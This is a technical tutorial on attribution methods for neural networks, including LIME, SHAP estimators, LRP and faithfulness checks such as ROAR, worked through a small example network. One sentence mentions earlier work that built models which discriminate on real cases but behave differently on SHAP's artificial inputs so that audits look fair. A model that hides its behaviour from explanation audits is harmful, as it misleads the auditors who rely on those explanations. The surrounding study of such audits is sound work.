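Some researchers repeat the whole procedure. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each case on a neural network that used patients' medical histories. Averaging 20 runs takes as much computation as one run with 20 times as many copies and reduces the noise by about as much, but separate runs also show how large the noise is. If a coefficient is positive in 11 runs and negative in 9, its sign is too uncertain to report.

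Setting a random seed makes every run identical but doesn't remove the noise, because a different seed would give a different answer. Seeds are useful for letting others reproduce a result, provided someone has checked how much the result depends on the seed.

A more ambitious approach is to choose the copies systematically. *Green LIME* (2025) applies the statistical theory of experimental design to learn more from fewer runs of the model. DLIME, described in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), uses clustering instead of random copies. The lime package also offers Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads random draws more evenly.

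With a fixed design, repeated runs of LIME agree, but the coefficients can still be wrong. Each of the two sets of four masks above is a standard balanced design, in which every feature is on twice and off twice. One always gives x₃ a coefficient of 1 and the other always gives it 3, because in both designs the effect of x₃ cannot be separated from the joint effect of x₁ and x₂. A larger design would fix this but require more runs of the model.

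Reporting how well the surrogate fits takes almost no extra work. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of the fit, and the lime package returns both R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original input. Comparing that prediction with the network's output (7.5 against 7 for A) shows how far off the surrogate is for that input.

A high R² does not guarantee that every coefficient is right, though. With all eight masks, R² is 0.97 both for equal weights and for r = 0.5, so it can't be used to decide whether the coefficient of x₂ should be 0 or −0.33. Most of the variation comes from x₁, so a surrogate can fit well and still be wrong about a weaker feature. With only four masks, R² is 1, because three coefficients and an intercept can always match four outputs from such a design. Calculating R² on copies not used in the fit avoids this second problem.

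None of the ways of dividing the page that Telnoff and colleagues tried gave an average R² above 0.571, so even the best surrogates missed, on average, more than 40% of the variation in the network's outputs. Using more perturbed copies of the page would make the coefficients more repeatable, but a linear surrogate still couldn't represent the joint effects of different parts of the page.

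## Computing SHAP values

LIME users have to choose a kernel width, which at A determines whether x₂ gets 0, −0.33 or −1. SHAP replaces this choice with a fixed rule from game theory, the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the prediction minus the baseline prediction.

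### Averaging over all orders

Start at the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. Each feature gets the change in output that occurs at its turn. This change can depend on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order. For A with a baseline of zeros, there are six:

| Order | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 6 | −1 | 2 |
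| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Every row sums to 7, so the averages do too, and the attribution is complete.

Many orders put the same features before feature i, so the usual formula groups them:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v is the value function. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. For x₁, the sum is 6/3 + 4/6 + 6/6 + 4/3 = 5.

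The Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the features involved. Here, x₁ and x₂ produce 6 and 1 on their own, and their joint effect is −2. Adding half of that to each gives Shapley values of 5 and 0.

So x₂ gets a Shapley value of zero, although both hidden units use it and setting it to zero would raise the output from 7 to 8. A feature that the network uses can have a Shapley value of zero if it raises the output in some orders and lowers it equally in others.

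The result changes with the baseline. If the baseline is (2, 2, 1), where the network predicts 3, the attributions for A must sum to 4, and they are 2, 1 and 1. All six orders give the same values this time because neither hidden unit's total falls below zero in any mixture of A and this baseline, so the network behaves like a linear model on these inputs. The attribution for x₂ is +1 even though raising x₂ at A lowers the output, because A's value of 1 is below the baseline's value of 2.

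For B with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 2. The basic LRP rule gave 0, 3 and 2, which do not account for x₂ keeping h₁ off. The Shapley values do, because in half the orders x₁ comes before x₂ and turns h₁ on, and x₂ then turns it off.

### What the axioms settle

Lundberg and Lee justify this rule with two requirements in addition to completeness. One, *missingness*, is that a feature whose switch is 0 in the original input gets an attribution of zero. This requirement seldom matters, because in most explanations every switch starts at 1.

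*Consistency* requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution is not lower in the second. The basic LRP rule can break this requirement. Raising x from 0 to 2 adds 1 to the output of the model ReLU(x − 1) and 1.5 to the output of the model 0.75x. At x = 2, however, LRP gives x a relevance of 2 in the first model, if the bias keeps its own share, and only 1.5 in the second.

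According to their theorem, only the Shapley values satisfy all three requirements for a given way of removing features. As stated, the theorem also needs *symmetry*, which requires equal attributions for two features that always contribute equally. Without symmetry, a method could always add the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, which gives 6, −1 and 2 at A. This method is complete, gives missing features zero and is consistent by their definition, but it doesn't produce the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, had listed symmetry as a separate axiom, following a 1985 proof by Peyton Young, but their 2017 paper calls it redundant.

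Asymmetric Shapley values drop symmetry by averaging over only some of the orders, such as those that put causes before their effects. The results then depend on how much causal knowledge the user supplies, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as the Shapley value does. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirty people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. The score was 2 for a patient with both symptoms, 5 for a patient with only one, and 0 for a patient with neither. Another 52 people read about three men who together earned money according to their best individual score in a quiz. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earned $5.

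The Shapley values are 1 and 1 for the symptoms, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. The second man gets a share because the group would still have earned $4 without the first. Lundberg and Lee found that the human answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, the other methods they tested.

The quiz is more informative than the symptom task, because the symptoms are interchangeable and any complete method that treats them alike must give each a value of 1. The published comparison also uses only the most common answer in each group, so it doesn't show how many people disagreed. At best, the studies show that Shapley values are a plausible way to divide credit in a model that people fully understand. They did not test whether SHAP helps anyone understand a neural network. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 evaluation that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether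 predictions were correct.

### What the axioms leave open

The theorem applies only after we choose how to remove features. In the earlier example, the model is f = x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Both features now equal 1 in the case being explained and have a mean of 0 in the data.

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
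| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x₁ and x₂** | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

The two versions differ only when x₂ alone is known, because its value implies that x₁ is 1 and only the conditional version uses this. Each attribution is the Shapley value of a different value function, so both are complete and satisfy every axiom, and the axioms can't determine which is right.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version. But Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, assumes that the features are independent and so computes the interventional version. Researchers who quote the definition and then run KernelSHAP may describe interventional values as conditional ones.

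Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, because one needs a model of how the features depend on one another and the other relies on off-manifold inputs. They describe earlier work that exploited this reliance by building models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's artificial inputs, so that the explanations looked fair.

Their other objections apply even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. Suppose a model multiplies d independent features with mean zero. Its average output is zero unless every feature is known, so each feature gets exactly 1/d of the prediction, even if one value is far larger than the rest. Shapley values also don't show how to change an outcome. For the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so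 x gets an attribution of +2. Raising x would lower the score, because 2 is the maximum, but the person might take the positive attribution as a reason to raise it.

Chen and colleagues respond to the first objection by arguing that the two versions suit different questions, so having both is not a flaw. One of their examples is a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input. The interventional version gave BMI no credit, while the conditional version gave it some and reduced the credit of the other features. An auditor could use this credit to find stand-ins for a sensitive feature, although they note that a simple correlation analysis could also find them.

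Chen and colleagues studied only linear models, so their reply doesn't cover the product or the quadratic model. The equal shares for a product are easier to defend than Kumar and colleagues suggest, because a 10% change in any factor changes the product by 10%, whatever the factor's size. The quadratic example is a sound warning against using SHAP values as advice, because they compare a prediction with a baseline and don't measure the effect of a further change.

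### Sampling orders

Each of the 2^M feature sets requires one network run per background case. With 20 features and 100 background cases, an exact explanation of one prediction takes about 100 million runs. No known algorithm avoids exponential growth for every network. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is #P-hard, which computer scientists consider even harder than NP-hard.

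Permutation sampling averages each feature's contributions over a random sample of orders. The contributions in each order add up to the correct total, so the estimate is complete however few orders it uses. At A, x₂ gets +1 in half the orders and −1 in the other half, so its estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 after 100 orders and 0.01 after 10,000. The estimate for x₃ is exact after one order because x₃ has no joint effects.

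One way to reduce the error is to follow each order with its reverse. The order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives 6, −1 and 2, and its reverse gives 4, 1 and 2. Their average is 5, 0 and 2, as it is for every other order and its reverse. This removes the error completely here because no joint effect involves more than two features. In other networks it usually reduces the error without removing it.

### KernelSHAP

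KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear surrogate as LIME, but without a complexity penalty and with these weights:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

Here |z′| is the number of switches that are on, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of masks with that many switches on. When every switch is off or every switch is on, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the network exactly at the baseline and at the input, so the surrogate is complete.

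At A, the two exact matches require an intercept of 0 and coefficients that sum to 7. The other six masks each have a weight of 1/3. Because the sum is fixed, a mask with one feature off gives an estimate of that feature's coefficient alone, as does the mask with only that feature on. With x₁ off, the output is 3, which leaves 4 for x₁. With only x₁ on, the output is 6. The best fit for x₁ is the average of 4 and 6, which is 5. The two estimates are 1 and −1 for x₂ and both 2 for x₃, so KernelSHAP returns exactly 5, 0 and 2.

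With more features, the weights become very uneven. With 15 features, a mask with a single switch on has about 1,700 times the weight of a mask with seven on. A mask with a single switch off has the same high weight, so copies near the baseline count as much as copies near the input. LIME's kernel gives high weight only to copies near the input. When Lundberg and Lee explained a decision tree with ten features in their 2016 paper, LIME's kernel reversed the direction of some of the estimated effects.

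KernelSHAP is exact only if it uses every mask, so with many features it has to sample masks. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than permutation sampling to reach similar accuracy. They tested this on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100.

### Deep SHAP and gradients

Deep SHAP uses the network's structure to avoid sampling masks. It divides the network into simple components, calculates Shapley values for each, and multiplies them backwards through the layers in the same way as DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients also needs access to the network, because it multiplies the average slope between the baseline and the input by the distance between them. With a baseline of zeros, both methods miss the exact values:

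| Method | Attributions at A | Attributions at B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 5, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| KernelSHAP with all masks | 5, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Deep SHAP | 6, −1, 2 | 0, 3, 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 6, −1, 2 | 0, 3, 2 |

All the attributions are complete, so checking the totals would not reveal the difference.

Deep SHAP goes wrong at h₁ because it treats the sum x₁ − x₂ and the ReLU as separate components. Each step is correct by itself, but combining them misses the case where x₂ is added before x₁, while the unit is off. Treating the whole hidden unit as one component would give the exact values of 5, 0 and 2, but the computation would grow exponentially with the unit's number of inputs, making it impractical for a unit with hundreds of them, as it is for the full network. Lundberg and Lee present Deep SHAP as an approximation that relies on independent features and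 a roughly linear network. For A against the baseline (2, 2, 1), where the network behaves linearly, Deep SHAP gives the correct values of 2, 1 and 1.

Integrated gradients has its own exact values, which can differ from the Shapley values because it raises all the features together rather than one at a time. On the line from zero to A, both hidden units stay on, so the slopes are constant. GradientSHAP averages slopes at random points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. With more samples it becomes less noisy, but it approaches an average of integrated gradients rather than the Shapley values.

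These methods remain popular because they require little computation. Deep SHAP needs little more than a forward and a backward pass for each baseline, and a gradient method needs one pass in each direction for each sampled point. The number of passes doesn't have to grow with the number of features, which makes it practical to explain an image pixel by pixel. For a network with few features, running KernelSHAP on some of the same cases would show how much accuracy the faster methods lose.

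### Newer estimators

The conditional version remains slow to compute even for simple models. Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a 2018 laptop to estimate the quantities for their linear gene-activity model. Most of the recent progress has been in getting more accurate Shapley values from a limited number of evaluations, with any value function.

Several new estimators build on paired sampling, which evaluates each mask together with its opposite, the mask with every switch reversed. Switching features on in some order and then in the reverse order also produces these pairs. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing works. The values of two opposite masks can be split into their average and half their difference, and only the difference affects the Shapley values. At A, for example, adding 10 to both the output with only x₁ on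 and the output with only x₁ off would leave all three attributions unchanged. Paired sampling lets the regression separate the difference from the average.

Their estimator, OddSHAP, models only the differences. It first fits decision trees to find the important joint effects and then includes those effects in the regression. Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with other estimators on eight tasks, allowing about 100 evaluations per feature. In this selection of their results, the mean squared error of permutation sampling is 100 in each column:

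| Estimator | Text, DistilBERT (14 features) | Image, ViT16 (16) | Health survey (79) | Crime data (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LeverageSHAP | 12 | 29 | 18 | 28 |
| RegressionMSR | 5 | 8 | 7 | 21 |
| OddSHAP | 7 | 11 | 2 | 5 |

LeverageSHAP (2025) refines KernelSHAP by giving the masks that most influence the regression a higher chance of being sampled. RegressionMSR (2025) fits a richer surrogate, such as a set of decision trees, and then corrects for the surrogate's errors. OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight tasks, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on the neural networks DistilBERT and ViT16.

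Comparisons like this need exact values, which have been hard to compute for neural networks with more than about 20 features. Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, VeriSHAP, can handle more features because it proves upper and lower bounds on a feature's contribution for whole groups of sets. At A, x₁ contributes 6 when x₂ is absent and 4 when x₂ is present, regardless of x₃. Splitting the sets once, by whether they contain x₂, therefore gives the exact value of 5 without trying every set. In general, VeriSHAP keeps splitting until the bounds are close enough or equal.

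This worked well on a network that recognises handwritten digits. With the image divided into 64 patches and a baseline of zero, VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds, even though 64 features form more than 10¹⁹ sets, because large groups of sets had the same value. It was less successful on tabular data, where it found exact values for at most 25 features, which took about five minutes. On three tabular datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not find tight bounds. The activation function also affects the running time. On one dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for one with the smooth tanh function.

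Boetius and colleagues used these exact values to confirm that LeverageSHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP on neural networks. TreeMSR, a tree-based estimator from the same work as RegressionMSR, varied greatly in performance between datasets. Choosing an estimator for a neural network based on results from other types of model is therefore risky.

Another approach uses earlier results to choose which mask to evaluate next. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) models the value function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. It then picks the pair of opposite masks that should reveal most about the Shapley values. It is as accurate as an earlier adaptive method, with up to 1,634 times less overhead. Given the same total computing time, it beat the non-adaptive estimators on average when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a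 second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. For a small network that runs in microseconds, evaluating more masks is usually a better use of the time than choosing them adaptively.

### Credit for unconnected inputs

Sampling error can make an irrelevant input look important. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. The units in these networks send all-or-nothing pulses, and the weights take only two or three values. After training, some pixels had a weight of zero to every hidden unit, so they could not affect the output. Kar and colleagues then ran the standard SHAP software and counted a pixel as relevant if the size of its attribution exceeded a fixed threshold.

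| Samples | Mean computing time | Share of "relevant" pixels with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 37% |

The exact interventional Shapley value of an unconnected pixel is zero, because switching the pixel on never changes the output. This and the fall in the error rate as the sample grows suggest that the errors come from the estimation rather than the theory. Kar and colleagues attribute them to SHAP treating the network as a black box, but permutation sampling does the same and gives such a pixel exactly zero from the first feature ordering, provided that the same background cases fill in the absent features before and after the switch.

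A regression with too few masks can make this mistake even in a tiny network. Removing h₂ from the example network leaves f = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so x₃ has no connection. The output at A is now 4, and the exact Shapley values are 5, −1 and 0. Suppose KernelSHAP samples only two masks, one with just x₁ on and one with just x₂ on, whose outputs are 6 and 0. It then attributes 6 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Completeness requires the three attributions to sum to 4, so x₃ gets −2 to offset the errors in the other two, although it has no effect on the output. Adding the two opposite masks restores the exact values.

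The percentages also depend on the threshold, since a lower one lets more noise through. A better threshold would be based on how much each attribution varies when the estimate is repeated with different random seeds. The attributions of unconnected pixels also show how large the sampling error is, because the true interventional value of these pixels is zero.

More samples will not, however, remove the credit that the conditional version gives to unused features such as BMI in the mortality model.

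## Checking attributions against the network

The example network is small enough to work through by hand, yet the methods disagree on whether x₂ raised or lowered its output at A:

| Method | Credit for x₂ at A | Choice behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Garson's algorithm | 50% | Ignores signs and the input |
| Connection weights | −1 | Adds up both routes as if every hidden unit were on |
| LRP, basic rule | −1 | Divides relevance by signed contributions |
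| LRP, epsilon rule, ε = 1 | −0.5 | Lets some relevance disappear |
| LRP, gamma rule, γ = 1 | 0.2 | Counts positive weights double |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | Drops negative contributions |
| DeepLIFT, baseline B | 0 | Compares A with B |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | −1 | Removes x₂ only from the full input |
| LIME, default kernel | −0.15 | Gives copies near A more weight |
| LIME, equal weights | 0 | Averages over all eight masks |
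| SHAP, baseline of zeros | 0 | Averages over all orders |
| SHAP, baseline (2, 2, 1) | 1 | Compares x₂ = 1 with x₂ = 2 |
| Deep SHAP, baseline of zeros | −1 | Handles each sum and its ReLU separately |

Garson's 50% is a share of the network's weights rather than of this prediction, so it has no sign and would be the same at B. The −1s describe the effect of x₂ when x₁ is present. In that case h₁ is on, and x₂ subtracts from it. LIME and SHAP can give x₂ a value of 0 because they also count cases without x₁, where x₂ raises the output by the same amount.

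Equal numbers can also come from unrelated choices, as the two credits of 1 do.

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, how the method perturbs the input, and which conservation rule it follows. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct. That is reasonable if the purpose of the attribution is unspecified, but once it is specified, some answers are wrong. For example, setting x₂ to zero at A raises the output from 7 to 8, so a credit of +1 has the wrong sign if the purpose is to predict the effect of removing x₂.

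### Faithfulness and plausibility

The *faithfulness* of an attribution is how well it describes what the network computes, and its *plausibility* is how well it agrees with what a person expects. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*, give the example of a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears, which makes sense to a person but doesn't prove that the network used the ears to recognise the cat. A heatmap that highlights a copyright tag in a photograph of a horse looks absurd, but it may correctly show that the network used the tag to recognise the horse.

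People can judge plausibility by looking. Faithfulness takes a test, and most users of these methods don't run one.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared about the top features, their order and their signs. Nearly all ignored differences in the numbers themselves, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values are on different scales.

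Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tables of data, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. One table described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, with a label for high or low risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on this table, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants.

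The methods agreed less on the news articles, where for most pairs fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words were in the same position in both lists. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

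Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair gives slopes and the second gives contributions, so their rankings can conflict without either being wrong.

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which one they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it appeared and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. One participant noted that gradient times input gave weight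 only to sensitive features such as age and race, possibly because of biased data. If the network does rely on those features, an auditor most needs to see that explanation, even though it looks the worst.

The study's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them. It comes from the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, although the interviews suggest a similar pattern.

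*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different attribution methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting attributions, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. Basic LRP, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP give exactly the same attributions at A, and these differ from the Shapley values.

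### Completeness, deletion and insertion

Completeness takes the least computation to check, since it needs only one run at the baseline and a subtraction. If the credits don't add up to the difference in output, the cause may be a programming error, relevance lost to biases, or too few steps in integrated gradients. Individual credits can be wrong even when their total is correct.

Deletion tests the ranking. It removes the features one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and records the output each time. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Insertion starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Here is deletion at A, with zeros for removed features:

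| Order of removal | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₃, x₂ (LRP, LIME, SHAP) | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ (Garson, output weight kept) | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The test reveals a flaw in Garson's ranking, because removing its top feature raises the output. But it can't distinguish the other methods from one another. All four LRP rules, LIME with any of the kernels and SHAP with a zero baseline rank the features in the same order, so they get the same curve, although the credit they give x₂ ranges from −1 to 1.

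Comparing each attribution with the effect of removing that feature alone (4, −1 and 2) would distinguish the methods. But LIME with a very narrow kernel calculates exactly these effects, so it would score best by definition. Any removal test favours methods that define importance by a similar kind of removal.

Removing features also produces off-manifold inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's accuracy fell from 76.7% on intact photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from the original network never having seen such pictures, rather than from lost information.

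A deletion curve may be steep because the removed pixels were important, or only because removing them confused the network. Mamalakis and colleagues add that even the steepest curve among the tested methods may be far from the steepest possible one, so the method that produced it may not have found the most important features.

### Randomizing the weights

An attribution that describes what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomizing the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing the attributions before and after. The test needs no further training, only new attributions for each randomized network.

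Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU, hardly changed even when no trained weights were left. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so they passed. Adebayo and colleagues got similar results when they compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels.

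For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. In the attributions for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the sizes of the attributions still correlated with the original ones. But the correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value, so the picture remains visible whatever the slopes are. A plot of only the sizes could therefore show a convincing bird even if the network can no longer recognise one.

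The check can reject a method that ignores the weights, but it is a poor way to rank the rest. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that random noise gets nearly the best possible score, because two noise maps are unrelated. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. Binder and several coauthors also developed LRP, which does badly on this test. This gives them a stake in criticising it, but the proof doesn't depend on who developed LRP.

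They also argue that a faithful attribution should partly survive randomization of the weights. We can see why in the example network, where h₁ is off at B and the output is therefore 5 times the output weight of h₂. If we replace the two output weights with random numbers, basic LRP still gives x₁ nothing and divides the rest between x₂ and x₃ in the ratio 3 to 2. This is correct, because the randomized network still ignores small changes in x₁, but a test that requires the pattern to change would count it as a failure.

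*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop passed.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the problem of damaged pictures was to retrain the network on them. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works like this:

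1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest attributions by the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The more accuracy falls when you remove the features an attribution ranks highest, the better the attribution is supposed to be. Hooker and colleagues first tried this test on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and a ranking that deliberately put the informative ones last. Accuracy fell early if they didn't retrain the model, as if the ranking were good, but if they did, it didn't fall until they began to remove the informative features.

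On three large image collections, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than choosing pixels at random and no better than an edge detector. VarGrad, which measures how much the attribution varies over noisy copies of the image, and SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared attributions, did far better than random. The experiment involved training 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets.

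ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that produced the attributions, so its results don't show that the popular methods fail. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, removing that one doesn't reduce accuracy after retraining, because the new network can use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant features are removed.

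Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more serious problem. Suppose each case has two random bits and the label equals the first. If an attribution correctly shows that a network relies on the second bit, ROAR removes that bit, and a new network can still predict every label, so the attribution scores poorly. A procedure that always selects the first bit, whatever the network uses, gets a perfect score because removing that bit makes the labels unpredictable. ROAR therefore rewards identifying inputs that carry information about the label, whether or not the network uses them.

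In photographs, the shape of the removed area also matters. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from each picture in a collection of bird photographs. Neither choice uses information about the network.

| Share removed | Accuracy after retraining, random pixels | Accuracy after retraining, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
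| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a missing rectangle. Blurring an attribution map makes the removed pixels form more compact areas. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the network. ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's flaws, had the same bias in 78 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so at least part of those methods' advantage may be due to the shape of the areas they removed.

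### Why the checks disagree

When Binder and colleagues covered patches of the image with a blurred copy, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The ranking was roughly reversed in the weight randomization test. Integrated gradients did worse than a random choice of pixels in ROAR, but was among the best methods on a benchmark with known answers.

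These results don't contradict each other, because the checks change different things. Covering patches changes the input but not the network, and gives better scores to maps that are right about whole areas. Weight randomization changes the network and gives better scores to any map that changes with it, including noise. ROAR replaces both the input and the network, and measures how much information about the label remains in the pictures.

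The checks are therefore safer for rejecting attributions than for ranking them. A map of pure noise does very well on weight randomization but fails the deletion test. An edge detector's map may pass the deletion test even though it can't change when the weights do.

Robustness, another common check, requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. Higgs and colleagues point out that this can be the wrong requirement for a physical system near a tipping point. It can also be wrong for the example network. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ rises from 2.9 to 3.1, h₁ turns off and the slope for x₂ changes from −1 to +1, so an explanation that reports the slopes faithfully must change abruptly too.

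### Benchmarks with known answers

None of these checks compares an attribution with the right answer, because for most networks nobody knows it. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore built a problem in which they did. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells and with realistic correlations between regions. The quantity to predict was a sum of one function per cell:

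F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function was piecewise linear and passed through zero, so the problem was non-linear but had no joint effects between cells. With a baseline of zeros, the true contribution of cell i is Cᵢ(xᵢ). A network with six hidden layers learned to predict F with an R² slightly above 0.99. Mamalakis and colleagues correlated its attributions with the true contributions on 100,000 test maps.

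| Method | Average correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | about 0 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, basic LRP | about 0.8 |
| Setting one cell at a time to zero | about 0.8 |

Gradients are slopes, and the benchmark tested for contributions, so the zeros in the first row don't mean that gradients are useless. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 did worse than basic LRP, even when Mamalakis and colleagues ignored the signs. In one example it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the prediction, when the Atlantic had lowered it. The rule gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so it can't show that some inputs raised the prediction while others lowered it.

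Even the best methods reached a correlation of only 0.8. Integrated gradients and setting one cell to zero would both give exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) if applied to F itself, a correlation of 1. The shortfall must therefore come from the network, which predicts almost as F does but has not learned the same contributions. A comparison with linear regression supports this. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied gradient times input to the regression, which had an R² of only 0.65, the correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.8 for the same method on the network.

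Correlated inputs are a likely reason a network can predict so well with the wrong contributions. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ make the same predictions. When both inputs are 1, their attributions against a zero baseline are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). Each pair is faithful to its own model, but the right model cannot be identified from any amount of data in which x₁ = x₂. The two attributions sum to 1 in every case, which is another reason to group dependent features.

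Higgs and colleagues cite *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) as early evidence, from synthetic experiments, that correlation between features can make attributions unstable or ambiguous. They add that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in realistic models of the Earth system.

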